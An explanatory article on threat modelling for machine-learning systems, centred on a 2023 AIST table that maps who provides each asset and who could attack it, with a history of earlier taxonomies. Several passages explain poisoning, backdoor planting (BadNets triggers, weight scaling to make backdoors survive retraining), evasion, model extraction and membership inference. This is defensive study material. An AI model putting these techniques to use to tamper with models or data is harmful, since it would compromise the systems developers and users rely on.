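# Mapping who provides each part of a machine-learning system and who could attack it

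## The parts of a machine-learning system and the attacks on them

A machine-learning system is an information system in which part of the software has learned its task from examples. Its developer often gets the examples, a ready-made model or the training programs from other parties, and whoever provides such a part can tamper with it. For example, a third party can poison a model it has trained before handing it over, and the poison can remain in the finished system even if the developer trains the model further on clean data and makes no mistakes. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) includes this among the typical attacks.

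A paper from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) includes a table of who provides each part of a machine-learning system and who could attack that part. How much harm a provider can do depends on which part they provide and when in the system's life it comes in.

### From examples to a running system

The AIST paper covers supervised learning, which finds a function from examples. Each example pairs an input with its correct answer, called a label, such as an e-mail with the label "spam". The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs the examples through the model, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and changes the parameters to reduce the error. In symbols, it searches for the parameters θ that minimise the sum of L(f(x; θ), y) over all training examples, where x is an input, y its label, f the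 model and L the loss function that scores each error. Before training starts, the developer sets the hyperparameters, which control how the training runs. Training derives the rule for recognising spam from the examples, so a person who changes the examples can change the rule.

Kawamoto and colleagues divide development into data collection, dataset construction, model learning, model deployment and additional learning. Operation, the period in which people use the system, begins after deployment. For example, a spam filter's data source is the mail that people send one another, and a message offering cheap watches enters development when someone collects a copy of it. In dataset construction, an engineer cleans the message, converts it into the numbers that the model takes as input and labels it "spam". The engineer also splits the examples into training data, validation data (for choosing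 hyperparameters) and test data (for a last check on the finished model). If the message is in the training data, it changes the parameters slightly during model learning, and the developer no longer needs it afterwards. In deployment, the developer builds the trained model into a software component and the component into a mail system.

A second message about watches arrives when the filter is in operation. An access control program decides whether to let it in, and a pre-processing program converts it into numbers. The component containing the model scores it, and a post-processing program turns the score into the output, here a move to the spam folder. A monitoring program tracks the whole system's behavior. The first message never passes through any of these programs, but it has a small effect on every verdict the filter gives. When the filter's quality drops because spammers have changed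 their habits, the developer may collect fresh mail and train the model again. This additional learning reopens the route from data source to model, perhaps with different providers.

### Asset, threat, vulnerability, control, attack surface

The AIST paper takes its security terms from the ISO/IEC 27000 series, a family of international standards for managing information security. An *asset* is anything that has value to an organisation and therefore needs protection, such as the filter's labelled mail. A *threat* is a potential cause of harm to assets, such as a spammer who slips false examples into that mail. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as the lack of a procedure for checking where the examples came from. It does no damage unless a threat exploits it. A *control* is a measure against the risk, such as a digital signature that lets the developer confirm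 who issued the dataset.

These definitions come from the 2018 editions. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new edition of the standard that opens the series, "is no longer a terminology document". The revision removed 65 definitions and left 12, according to *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, a notice on the specialist site ISO27001security.

Kawamoto and colleagues use the definition of *attack surface* in IEC 62443, a standard for industrial control systems: the physical and functional interfaces that an attacker can reach and perhaps exploit. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition: the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The address at which the spam filter receives mail is one such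 point. For the development period, though, the AIST team includes every asset that goes into model learning: data sources, datasets, pre-trained models, the trained model itself and the *learning mechanism*, meaning the software and settings that turn a dataset into a trained model. Other organisations may hold several of these assets, and a developer who draws the boundary around the running software will leave them out.

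Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, use a different list of assets, which includes access keys, storage, servers, routers and firewalls. They also sort threats into insider threats, which usually come from a trusted member of the system such as an employee, and outsider threats, which come from a remote system. A dataset vendor fits neither description well, because it works outside the developer's organisation but the developer brings its data into the system.

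### Poisoning and backdoors

*Data poisoning* is tampering with a data source or dataset so that the trained model misbehaves, wastes resources or leaks information. The attacker can add examples, alter existing ones or change their labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an early case involving spam filters. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more good mail. Such broad damage usually shows in the filter's accuracy figures, but targeted poisoning barely changes them because it spoils the answers for only a few chosen inputs. An attacker can also poison the validation and test data so that the developer's checks miss the problem.

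*Model poisoning* has the same aims, but the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model, the learning mechanism or the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues define it as control over the model and its parameters, and list control over source code as a separate capability. The AIST definition is wider. It also covers training software, so it includes attacks by a contractor who trains the model for the developer or by a cloud platform that offers training as a service. The wider definition is more useful for finding attackers among providers, because such a contractor can spoil a model without altering the data.

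A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and an attacker can plant it through the data or the model. Gu and colleagues built the first by data poisoning in 2017 and called it BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class and then assigned any image with the patch to it. It worked normally on images without the patch, which is why ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor.

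A backdoor may survive when the next developer trains the model further. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of a network's final layers on clean data, which is close to the case at the start of this section. One defence removes some of the network's nodes and then retrains it, but the model may lose accuracy if the developer has too little data for retraining. Detection is even less promising. Kawamoto and colleagues point to a method by Goldwasser and colleagues that uses cryptography to plant backdoors no inspection can detect.

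### Attacks through the model's input

The remaining attacks leave the parts alone and work by feeding inputs to a model that someone else has trained.

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker gives the model an adversarial example, a slightly altered version of a normal input that makes the model answer wrongly. In the classic formulation, the attacker starts from an input x and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model assign x + δ to the class the attacker wants. For images, δ can be too faint for a person to see. It can also be a physical object, and researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples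 among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring, without optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues still describe building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

In *model extraction*, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to work out its architecture, hyperparameters or parameters, or to train an imitation that behaves the same way. This exposes the owner's trade secret and gives the attacker a copy on which to prepare other attacks.

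*Leakage of training data* is a similar technique, but it targets the data used to train the model. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which for a medical model may reveal that the person was a patient. Other variants infer a missing attribute of a record, rebuild a whole record or estimate general properties of the dataset. The provider can be the victim, because a customer who receives a company's pre-trained model can probe it for the company's own data. Kawamoto and colleagues list that customer among the possible attackers.

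In a *sponge attack*, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2021, an attacker designs inputs that drive up a neural network's energy use and response time. Enough of these inputs can deny service to other users, and in a safety-critical system a late decision may be as harmful as a wrong one.

### When the attacker acts and when the damage appears

The timings below follow the AIST paper.

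| Attack | When the attacker acts | When the damage appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection, dataset construction or model learning | Operation |
| Model poisoning | Delivery of the pre-trained model, model learning or deployment | Operation |
| Backdoor | Any of the phases above, then operation, to supply the trigger | Operation, once the trigger arrives |
| Evasion | Operation | Operation, with the altered input |
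| Model extraction | Operation, usually over many queries | Operation, and later if the attacker uses the copy |
| Leakage of training data | Operation, or whenever a recipient holds the model; sometimes after poisoning in development | When the attacker reads the answers |
| Sponge attack | Operation; in "sponge poisoning", development | Operation |

A provider can complete a poisoning attack before the system exists. The provider needs no account on the running system and may have no further contact with the developer. An operator who checks the records from the week the damage appears will find no intruder, because the tampering happened earlier, in another organisation. A developer who considers only the people able to reach the finished system will therefore miss the providers.

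Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. Kawamoto and colleagues treat presenting the trigger to the system as a separate threat, which they expect an end-user to carry out. A provider who plants a backdoor therefore also needs access to the system's input, or an accomplice who has it. That access may be easy to get. Wenger and colleagues poisoned face-recognition models with sunglasses and earrings as the triggers, and anybody can wear those in front of a camera.

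### Theft, intrusion and what the attacker knows

All the attacks above work through what the trained model has learned or what its answers reveal. Conventional attacks can cause the same losses by other means. An intruder can steal a model by copying its file from a server, a threat information security has long dealt with, but an attacker who reconstructs the model from its answers doesn't need to break in. Similarly, a thief can take patient records from the developer's computers, while an attacker who uses membership inference needs only permission to query the model. Kawamoto and colleagues leave theft and ordinary software faults to the existing standards, and Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction.

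A conventional intrusion often opens the way to an attack on the machine learning itself. The AIST team calls such an intrusion a *pre-attack*. For example, an attacker might exploit a flaw in a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which developers use to build and train models, to install a backdoor in the library or in the models it produces. This can happen even if the developer's own code has no faults.

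An attacker who steals a model can also mount a *white-box* attack, which uses the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker can calculate how each number in an input affects the loss and use this to push the input directly towards a wrong answer. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to learn from the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers who cannot make even that many queries build a substitute model, prepare adversarial examples against it and rely on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others.

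A *gray-box* attack falls between a white-box and a black-box attack, but the taxonomies define it differently. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker also requires knowledge of the training data. An attacker who downloads a published model but has never seen its training data is therefore white-box under AIST's definition and gray-box under NIST's.

The developer's choice of parts affects how much an attacker can know. If a system runs a public pre-trained model unchanged, anyone can obtain its parameters, so Kawamoto and colleagues advise developers to fine-tune or otherwise process such a model before deploying it. They also say that evasion can succeed more often against a model trained only on a single public dataset, and they cite experiments suggesting that a model is easier to extract when its developer started from a public pre-trained one. In these cases, the attacker can obtain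 the same parts as the developer without any hostile act by the providers.

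## 2006 to 2022: from outside attackers to lists of assets and actors

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want. The first threat models for machine learning defined attackers by what they could do to the training data or the finished model. From 2017, researchers and companies also asked who had supplied the data and the model.

### Attackers who send data to the system

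Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks by their influence on learning. A *causative* attack changes training through the training data, while an *exploratory* attack leaves training unchanged and probes the trained system for mistakes or information. They also classified attacks by whether the attacker wants one particular error or any error, and by whether the errors let intrusions through or make the system too unreliable to use.

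Their running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a network and labels each event "normal" or "intrusion". They asked whether an attacker could send the detector events that make it malfunction. This attacker supplies none of the detector's parts and can affect the training data only through the network traffic that the detector collects and learns from.

Barreno and colleagues calculated how many points an attacker needs for such an attack on a simple detector. The detector accepts as normal everything inside a sphere of fixed radius centred on the mean of its training points. When it retrains, it adds only points that it has already accepted. To make it accept an intrusion outside the sphere, the attacker places points at the sphere's edge, on the line from the centre to the intrusion, so that the mean moves towards the intrusion at the next retraining. The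 attacker repeats this until the sphere covers the intrusion. If the detector starts with N honest points and the centre has to move by D times the radius, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points. With 1,000 honest points, moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points, and moving it by two radii takes at least 6,390.

The formula assumes that nobody tampered with the N starting points. A vendor who supplied them could have misplaced the sphere before the detector went into service, without sending the detector any traffic.

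An older result that Barreno and colleagues cite has the same limit. In 1993, Kearns and Li proved that, in general, a learner can keep its error rate down to ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the examples, whereas a company that supplies the whole dataset controls all of them.

In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis from the learning algorithm to the whole path that data take through a system. In a car that recognises traffic signs, a camera takes a picture, software turns it into numbers, the model identifies the sign, and the car brakes or drives on. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, for example by altering the sign, corrupting the model or changing its output before it reaches the brakes. An attacker can also interfere when training data are collected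 and checked.

Papernot and colleagues ranked attackers by their access and knowledge. During training, the weakest attacker can only read some of the data, which may be enough to build a substitute model and test attacks on it. A stronger one can insert or alter examples. The strongest can change the learning algorithm, which they call *logic corruption*, and they describe this attacker as "very powerful and difficult to defend against". They do not say who would have such access, so an intruder with a stolen password and a contractor hired to run the training would count as the same attacker, although a developer would need very different measures against them.

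### BadNets: the trainer as the attacker

By 2017 training a large image network could take weeks on many machines, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) bases its threat model on these two arrangements. The threat model has only two parties, a user who wants a network and an attacker who trains and supplies it.

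In the outsourced-training scenario, the user sends the trainer a dataset and the design of the network, and the trainer sends back the parameters. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, the user withholds a validation set and accepts the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches a target. A malicious trainer has to meet the target without seeing the validation set, while making the network answer wrongly whenever the input contains the trigger. The trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector, because the user has fixed the design, so the ordinary parameters have to produce both behaviours. The trainer may, however, add training examples, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand.

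In the model-reuse scenario, the user downloads a network from a public repository and adapts it to a new task by *transfer learning*, which means retraining part of the network on the user's own data. The attack is harder in this scenario because the attacker does not control the retraining.

Gu and colleagues first used handwritten digits to test their attack on outsourced training. They planted the backdoor by data poisoning, adding mislabelled copies of training images marked with a trigger. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. A network of the same design trained without the backdoor misread 0.5% of digits. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images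 with the trigger. Another version, which made the network read each marked digit as the next one up, worked more than 99% of the time.

The second experiment used a network that finds and classifies traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images from US roads. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They averaged 87.1% to 90.2% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The yellow-square and flower versions would probably pass a user's validation test, though the bomb version might miss a strict accuracy target. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with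 95% confidence.

To test model reuse, they took a backdoored US network and adapted it, as a user might, to recognise Swedish signs. They kept the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The table gives the share of Swedish signs that each resulting network classified correctly.

| Starting point for the Swedish network | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
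|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger response multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger response multiplied by 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form. The trigger lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the network without the backdoor, though it did not cause one chosen sign to be classified as another. The backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the other on clean signs, so an accuracy test would have given the user no reason for suspicion. Gu and colleagues traced the effect to groups of neurons in the last layer the user had kept. These neurons became active only when the trigger was present, and retraining the later layers did not change them.

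An attacker can strengthen the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed those neurons. The last two rows of the table show the results. The 25% drop that Gu and colleagues report in their abstract comes from multiplying by 20. The stronger versions are easier to notice because they also reduce accuracy on clean signs.

Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained such models in practice. The Caffe Model Zoo, which they call the most popular repository of the time, listed 39 models on a wiki. An attacker could edit the wiki to point to a backdoored model, break into the server that stored the files, or replace a file during an unencrypted download. The repository's defence was a hash, a short fingerprint that lets a user check whether a file has changed. Twenty-two entries had no hash. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under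 it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had forgotten to update the hash. They recommended digital signatures for models, which would help against impostors and tampering in transit but not against a dishonest trainer, who could sign a backdoored model.

Earlier work on poisoning had usually given the attacker a limited share of the training data and no control over the training program. Gu and colleagues dropped both limits because neither applies to a contractor who trains the network. The user agrees to give the trainer the power that Papernot and colleagues called logic corruption. The experiments show that an attack by such a trainer could succeed, but they are not evidence that any commercial trainer had tried one.

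### Microsoft, Berryville and ENISA: the first inventories

After BadNets, several organisations drew up general lists of what could go wrong in a machine-learning system. A developer who wants to find attackers among providers needs such a list to record who supplies each asset and to allow for assets that nobody supplies. For example, a driving system takes pictures of public roads, but no supplier is responsible for what happens on them.

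*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own security reviews, came close to meeting the first requirement. It tells builders to assume that an attacker has compromised the data provider as well as the data. In one example, a company trains its models on oil-futures data copied from a well-known and trusted website. The provider is honest, but an attacker breaks into the website's database and can then poison the company's training data at will.

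Two of the eleven threats that Marshall and colleagues describe involve a dishonest provider. A supplier of machine-learning services can offer an algorithm with a hidden function that recovers the customer's private training data, or an outside trainer can return a model that classifies a particular virus as harmless. In a third threat, an attacker poisons the models in a shared repository such as Caffe's. Marshall and colleagues advise builders to train sensitive models in-house and, if they discover that a trainer was malicious, to stop trusting both the model and any training data from the same source.

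Marshall and colleagues also give reviewers questions about who can contribute to the training data, which third parties provide data or ready-made models, and how the team verifies that those parties are trustworthy. A team that answers them will have recorded many of its providers, although the guidance has no table that pairs each asset with its provider. The closest the guidance comes to describing an asset with no provider is a warning about uncurated public datasets, but these still have contributors and usually a host. For instance, it tells reviewers to ask whether the operators of an online data store can report a break-in to the people who use their data, whereas a public road has no operator who could report a tampered sign to them.

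In 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, published a risk analysis for designers. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) describes it as a list of 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system, from which the institute picked a top ten. The institute sorted the risks by the component they affect. A generic system has no actual suppliers, so a team can learn from the list that a dataset may be untrustworthy, but has to work out for itself who, if anyone, supplied its own dataset.

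*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separately lists the actors in a system's life cycle, the assets and the "threat actors" who might attack them. ENISA wanted organisations to use shared models and vocabulary to manage threats among many parties, and it identified the supply chain as particularly important. Two annexes match the assets and the threats to phases of the life cycle, but neither matches an asset to the actor who supplies it, so readers have to combine the lists themselves. A list of actors also has no obvious place to note that an asset has no supplier.

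### Access to assets in a production system

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) contains a much more detailed inventory. Using the machine-learning platforms of Uber and Google as references, it lists 15 assets, from the "data lake", where a company stores its raw data, to the program that monitors the model's performance. It also lists 11 kinds of access that an attacker might have, eight threats and 21 attack techniques, and links each technique to the access and knowledge it needs.

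An attacker can poison a model without ever having seen it. The attacker needs write access to the training data, a reference dataset that resembles it, and the ability to query the finished model. They train a substitute model on the reference data, calculate which false examples would damage the substitute most, and insert those examples into the real training set. The attack relies on transferability, which holds for poisoned examples as well as altered inputs.

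A defender can learn from the entry which permissions to restrict, but not who already has them for good reasons. For example, Bitton and colleagues include data labelling among their assets, but not the company that might do the labelling and would need write access. They describe their attacker, an "individual, group, or state", by access and knowledge, so the inventory does not record providers.

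The list of assets also begins inside the organisation. Data become an asset when they reach the data lake, and the list omits the vendor or street they came from. Bitton and colleagues do include one kind of access outside the organisation, where an attacker may be able to manipulate what a sensor measures, for instance by changing an object in front of a camera. This is close to the problem of an unmanaged source, but they list it as something an attacker can do and do not record whether anyone is in charge of the scene.

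The distinction matters more in production than in research. According to Bitton and colleagues, a data scientist on a research project usually works with a fixed dataset on one machine. A production system collects live data and retrains its model frequently, so anyone who can influence the data source gets repeated opportunities to affect the model, much like the attacker who sent traffic to Barreno and colleagues' detector.

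### STRIDE-AI: one asset, step by step

Mauri and Damiani started from STRIDE, a method Microsoft engineers had devised for ordinary software. Its name comes from the initials of six threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that an action took place), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Each threat violates one security property. For example, tampering violates integrity and spoofing violates authenticity. Mauri and Damiani redefined these properties for machine learning and worked out which properties each type of asset needs.

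They tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for Light-source, a European renewable-energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to data-logger cards, which sign them digitally and pass them to Light-source. The company prepares the data and streams them to TOREADOR, a platform from an EU research project, where the model is trained and run. Mauri and Damiani followed one asset, the stream of training data, through the whole analysis:

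1. The stream consists of labelled data, and labelled data need integrity and authenticity.
2. The matching threats are tampering and spoofing.
3. The analyst and the developers work out how each threat could come about. For spoofing, an attacker could pose as TOREADOR to Light-source, or as Light-source to TOREADOR. For tampering, an attacker could inject false readings or change the labels on real ones.
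4. They then remove what the system already prevents. The loggers' signatures rule out injected readings. They do not protect the labels, because Light-source adds those after the loggers have signed the data.
5. The analyst scores each remaining threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing gets 5, 2, 4, 2 and 7, an average of 4.0. Tampering gets 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4. Both count as medium risks.

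The fourth step is the most useful because it finds a specific gap between the signing of the readings and the labelling. The scores deserve less weight. Mauri and Damiani themselves warn that such ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and a difference of 0.4 could easily disappear if another analyst did the scoring.

Their definition of integrity, which requires that no *unauthorised* third party can change or add to the information, also affects which attackers the method finds. An employee of Light-source who is authorised to label the data and labels them falsely does not violate integrity in this sense, although the damage to the model is the same as if an intruder had changed the labels.

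STRIDE-AI has no column for providers, but they appear among its examples of known attacks. Mauri and Damiani mention reports of companies that published biased raw data, hoping competitors would train on it and end up with worse products. An analyst can therefore learn that a data owner may be hostile, but the method does not require the analyst to record who owns the data in the system being analyzed. It also has no entry for an asset without a provider.

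In 2022 the two researchers extended the method with a failure analysis borrowed from engineering. The people responsible for an asset first list what it should do, that list is used to work out how the asset could fail, and a security analyst maps the failures to threats. When the researchers applied these steps to the trained model, they found that someone with access to the remote platform could double the model's response time by moving it to a slower processor. The extension names roles in the analysis, such as the owner of a category of assets, but the person in the company who is responsible for a dataset may have bought it from someone else.

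### Owners of each part

*Securing the ML Lifecycle* (Kempka and Schaad, 2022), published in the journal of the Industry IoT Consortium, came closest to a map of who supplies what. One figure shows the life cycle, the assets and the stakeholders together. Kempka and Schaad write that the training data, the training code, the trained model, the code that runs it and the queries that users send may each have a different owner. The computers may belong to yet another party, such as a cloud company.

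One of Kempka and Schaad's cases is a hospital that analyses medical images with a commercial model. To improve the model with its own images, the hospital sends them to a cloud platform on which a commercial provider has set up its training infrastructure. The hospital supplies the new training data, and the company behind the model supplies the original model. Kempka and Schaad name the parties but do not work through what each could do to the other. The hospital could poison a model that the company may later sell to others, and the company could return a backdoored model or keep the patients' images. Most of the attackers in their paper have no stated role. An exception is the cloud operator, which they suggest treating as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it does its job correctly but may look at the data.

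An asset's owner and its supplier can be different parties. Kempka and Schaad were partly concerned with licensing and trade secrets, where the owner is the one who stands to lose. To find potential attackers, a developer needs to know who handled the asset before it arrived, including any labelling firm or data broker that never owned it.

Kempka and Schaad assume that "some entity" owns the training data or has acquired similar rights. That is reasonable for a finished dataset, because somebody took the pictures and stored them. The assumption does not extend to the place where the pictures were taken, because anyone who can walk up to a road sign can change what the camera records. The AIST table of 2023 lists who provides each asset and allows for assets that have no provider.

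## 2023: a table of who provides each asset and who could attack it

In January 2023 Kawamoto and colleagues published a table with twelve rows, one for each asset in the life cycle of a machine-learning system. Each row lists the parties who might provide the asset, and six rows include "nobody" as an option. A developer picks the option in each row that fits their system and uses these choices to work out the possible attackers.

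Kawamoto and colleagues call their work a taxonomy and do not present it as a procedure. Their tables build on one another, though, and a developer can use them in this order:

1. List the assets in the system's development and operation.
2. Record who provides each asset, or that nobody does.
3. List everyone who could tamper with each asset.
4. Trace the flow of data back from the possible damage to find every asset whose weaknesses contribute to it.
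5. Choose controls for those assets, starting with the most urgent.

### The assets

The codes in the tables below are the ones Kawamoto and colleagues use.

| Code | Asset | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Data source | The population, process or environment that the raw data come from |
| A2 | Dataset | Processed data for training and testing |
| A3 | Pre-trained model | A model that a third party trained earlier |
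| A4 | Learning mechanism | Hyperparameters, training and test programs, development software |
| A5 | Trained model | The result of running the learning mechanism on the dataset |
| A6 | System | The information system that runs the model and uses its output |
| A7 | Data source for operation | Where the inputs come from once the system is in use |
| A8 | Data for operation | The inputs themselves |
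| A9 | Computing environment and operating organisation | The machines the system runs on and the organisation that runs it |
| A10 | System output | The data that the system produces |
| A11 | Data source for additional learning | Where the data for later retraining come from |
| A12 | Dataset for additional learning | The data for later retraining |

A data source and the data collected from it have separate rows because an attacker can change one without touching the other. For example, an attacker could put tape on a road sign or edit a stored photograph of it.

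Development, operation and additional learning each have their own data source, because different people may control each source. For example, a speech recogniser might be trained on recordings of actors in a studio and then used in customers' kitchens. The studio manager can spoil the training recordings but not the audio from the kitchens.

Kawamoto and colleagues divide the system itself (A6) into seven parts.

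| Code | Part of the system | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A6.1 | Access control program | Controls the input of data |
| A6.2 | Pre-processing program | Converts raw data into input for the model |
| A6.3 | Machine-learning component | Runs the trained model |
| A6.4 | Post-processing program | Processes the model's output |
| A6.5 | Monitoring and risk treatment program | Watches the system's behaviour and deals with risks |
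| A6.6 | Other conventional software | Everything else in the system that does not use machine learning |
| A6.7 | Specification and related information | Describes the datasets, the models and the system's design |

The specification is information rather than software. It also covers datasets and models that resemble the ones in use, since an attacker can use them to build a substitute model. A developer who trains on a public dataset cannot keep it secret and must rely on other controls.

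### The stakeholders

| Code | Stakeholder | Who this may be |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Manager of data sources | For example, researchers who run the experiment that yields the data |
| P2 | Data provider | A data owner, curator, engineer or broker |
| P3 | Model provider | A company or group that supplies pre-trained models |
| P4 | Learning mechanism provider | A supplier of training programs, test programs or development software, or an outside party that does the training |
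| P5 | System developer | The party that builds the system and may retrain it later |
| P6 | Manager of data sources for operation | As P1, for the inputs |
| P7 | Data provider for operation | As P2, for the inputs |
| P8 | System operator | The party that runs the system, for itself or as a service |
| P9 | End-user | A person who enters data to use the service |
| P10 | Manager of data sources for additional learning | As P1, for retraining |
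| P11 | Data provider for additional learning | As P2, for retraining |
| P12 | Model user | A third party that receives a pre-trained model from the developer and builds on it |

One company may fill several of these roles, and some roles may be empty. For instance, a system has no end-users if only its operator uses it.

The model user, who might probe a pre-trained model for its training data, is the only stakeholder who provides nothing to the system.

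### The table of situations

The central table combines the assets with the stakeholders. For each asset, Kawamoto and colleagues consider who might provide it. They call each possibility a *situation* and give it a code. In situation S2a, for example, an outside data provider supplies the dataset, and in S2b the system developer makes it.

| Asset | Phase | Who may provide it | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
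| Data source | Development | Its manager, or nobody | 2 |
| Dataset | Development | Data provider, or system developer | 2 |
| Pre-trained model | Development | Model provider, or nobody | 2 |
| Learning mechanism | Development | Learning mechanism provider, or system developer | 2 |
| Trained model | Development | System developer | 1 |
| System | Both | System developer in development and system operator in operation | 1 |
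| Data source for operation | Operation | Its manager, or nobody | 2 |
| Data for operation | Operation | Data provider, end-user, or system operator | 3 |
| Computing environment and operating organisation | Operation | System operator | 1 |
| System output | Operation | Nobody | 1 |
| Data source for additional learning | Additional learning | Its manager, or nobody | 2 |
| Dataset for additional learning | Additional learning | Data provider, system developer, or nobody | 3 |

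"Nobody" means different things in different rows. It can mean that no one controls the asset, as with what happens at a public roadside, or that the asset doesn't exist, as with a pre-trained model when the developer trains from scratch.

Four assets have one situation, six have two and two have three. If the answer in one row does not limit the answers in the others, the number of combinations is

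1⁴ × 2⁶ × 3² = 576.

Kawamoto and colleagues give the same product in a footnote and describe the result as around 500.

However, two of the rows probably depend on each other. The paper does not explain what "nobody" means for the additional-learning dataset. The most natural reading is that the developer never retrains the system, so there is no data source for additional learning either. In the product above, these two rows account for 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. On this reading they account for five, because two possible sources times two possible providers gives four, and the case of no retraining adds one. The other ten rows give 2⁵ × 3 = 96 combinations, so the total is 96 × 5 = 480.

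Either total measures the variety of systems the table covers. A developer with one system has to fill in only the eight rows that offer a choice. A system with several assets of the same kind takes more work. For example, a developer who buys one dataset and makes another needs two dataset rows, because different people could tamper with each. The answers go out of date when the developer changes supplier.

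### From providers to attackers

Kawamoto and colleagues use the table of situations to identify possible attackers. Anyone who provides an asset could manipulate it, so every provider is a possible attacker. They then add insiders at the developer or operator, and external attackers.

When a developer buys a dataset, three parties could attack it. The data provider could do so because it supplies the data, and a dishonest engineer at the developer could do so because staff work with the dataset after delivery. An external attacker could also get at the data while the developer is building the dataset or training the model. If the developer makes the dataset in-house, only the engineer and the external attacker remain.

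The following table does this for every asset an attacker can manipulate. It has no column for external attackers because they would appear in every row.

| Asset | Attack | Provider or user who could attack | Insider who could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source, including the one for additional learning | Data poisoning | Its manager | None |
| Dataset, including the one for additional learning | Data poisoning | Data provider | Developer |
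| Pre-trained model | Model poisoning | Model provider | Developer |
| Learning mechanism | Model poisoning | Learning mechanism provider | Developer |
| Trained model | Model poisoning | None | Developer |
| System | Malicious input | End-user | Developer, operator |
| Data source for operation | Malicious input | Its manager | None |
| Data for operation | Malicious input | Data provider, end-user | Operator |

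If nobody manages a data source, its row in the table lists the external attacker as the only possible attacker. The developer then has no supplier to vet or hold to a contract.

Once a system is in operation, the most likely attacker depends on who uses it. For an evasion attack made without knowledge of the model's parameters, Kawamoto and colleagues normally assume that the end-user enters the altered input. If the operator is the only user, Kawamoto and colleagues instead consider the data provider, the manager of the data source and external attackers. These attackers can alter the physical surroundings, for example by printing adversarial images or playing adversarial audio, or corrupt the device that takes the pictures.

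The developer then has to ask how each attacker would reach the asset. A provider already has it, but an external attacker may first need a pre-attack to get access. During development, a pre-attack could exploit a weakness in the data source, the framework that delivers the data, or the development software or environment. During operation, the targets are the system, its computing environment and the organisation that runs it. An attacker who wants the model's parameters might break into the system, reverse-engineer the model or use a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical traces such as a device's power consumption. Conventional security measures can stop many of these pre-attacks and so protect the machine learning.

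The resulting list shows who could attack, but not who has a motive. For example, a university with a long record of careful data collection and an anonymous uploader both appear as "data provider".

### From the damage back to the weak points

An attack can succeed because of weaknesses in assets that the attacker never touches. To find these weaknesses, Kawamoto and colleagues trace the flow of data backwards. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer because somebody poisoned its dataset. The answer came from the machine-learning component, which contains the trained model. The learning mechanism produced that model from the dataset, and the dataset came from the data source. At each point, the developer can ask why nothing stopped the poisoning or weakened its effect.

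| Attack | Assets the attacker manipulates | Assets with relevant weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
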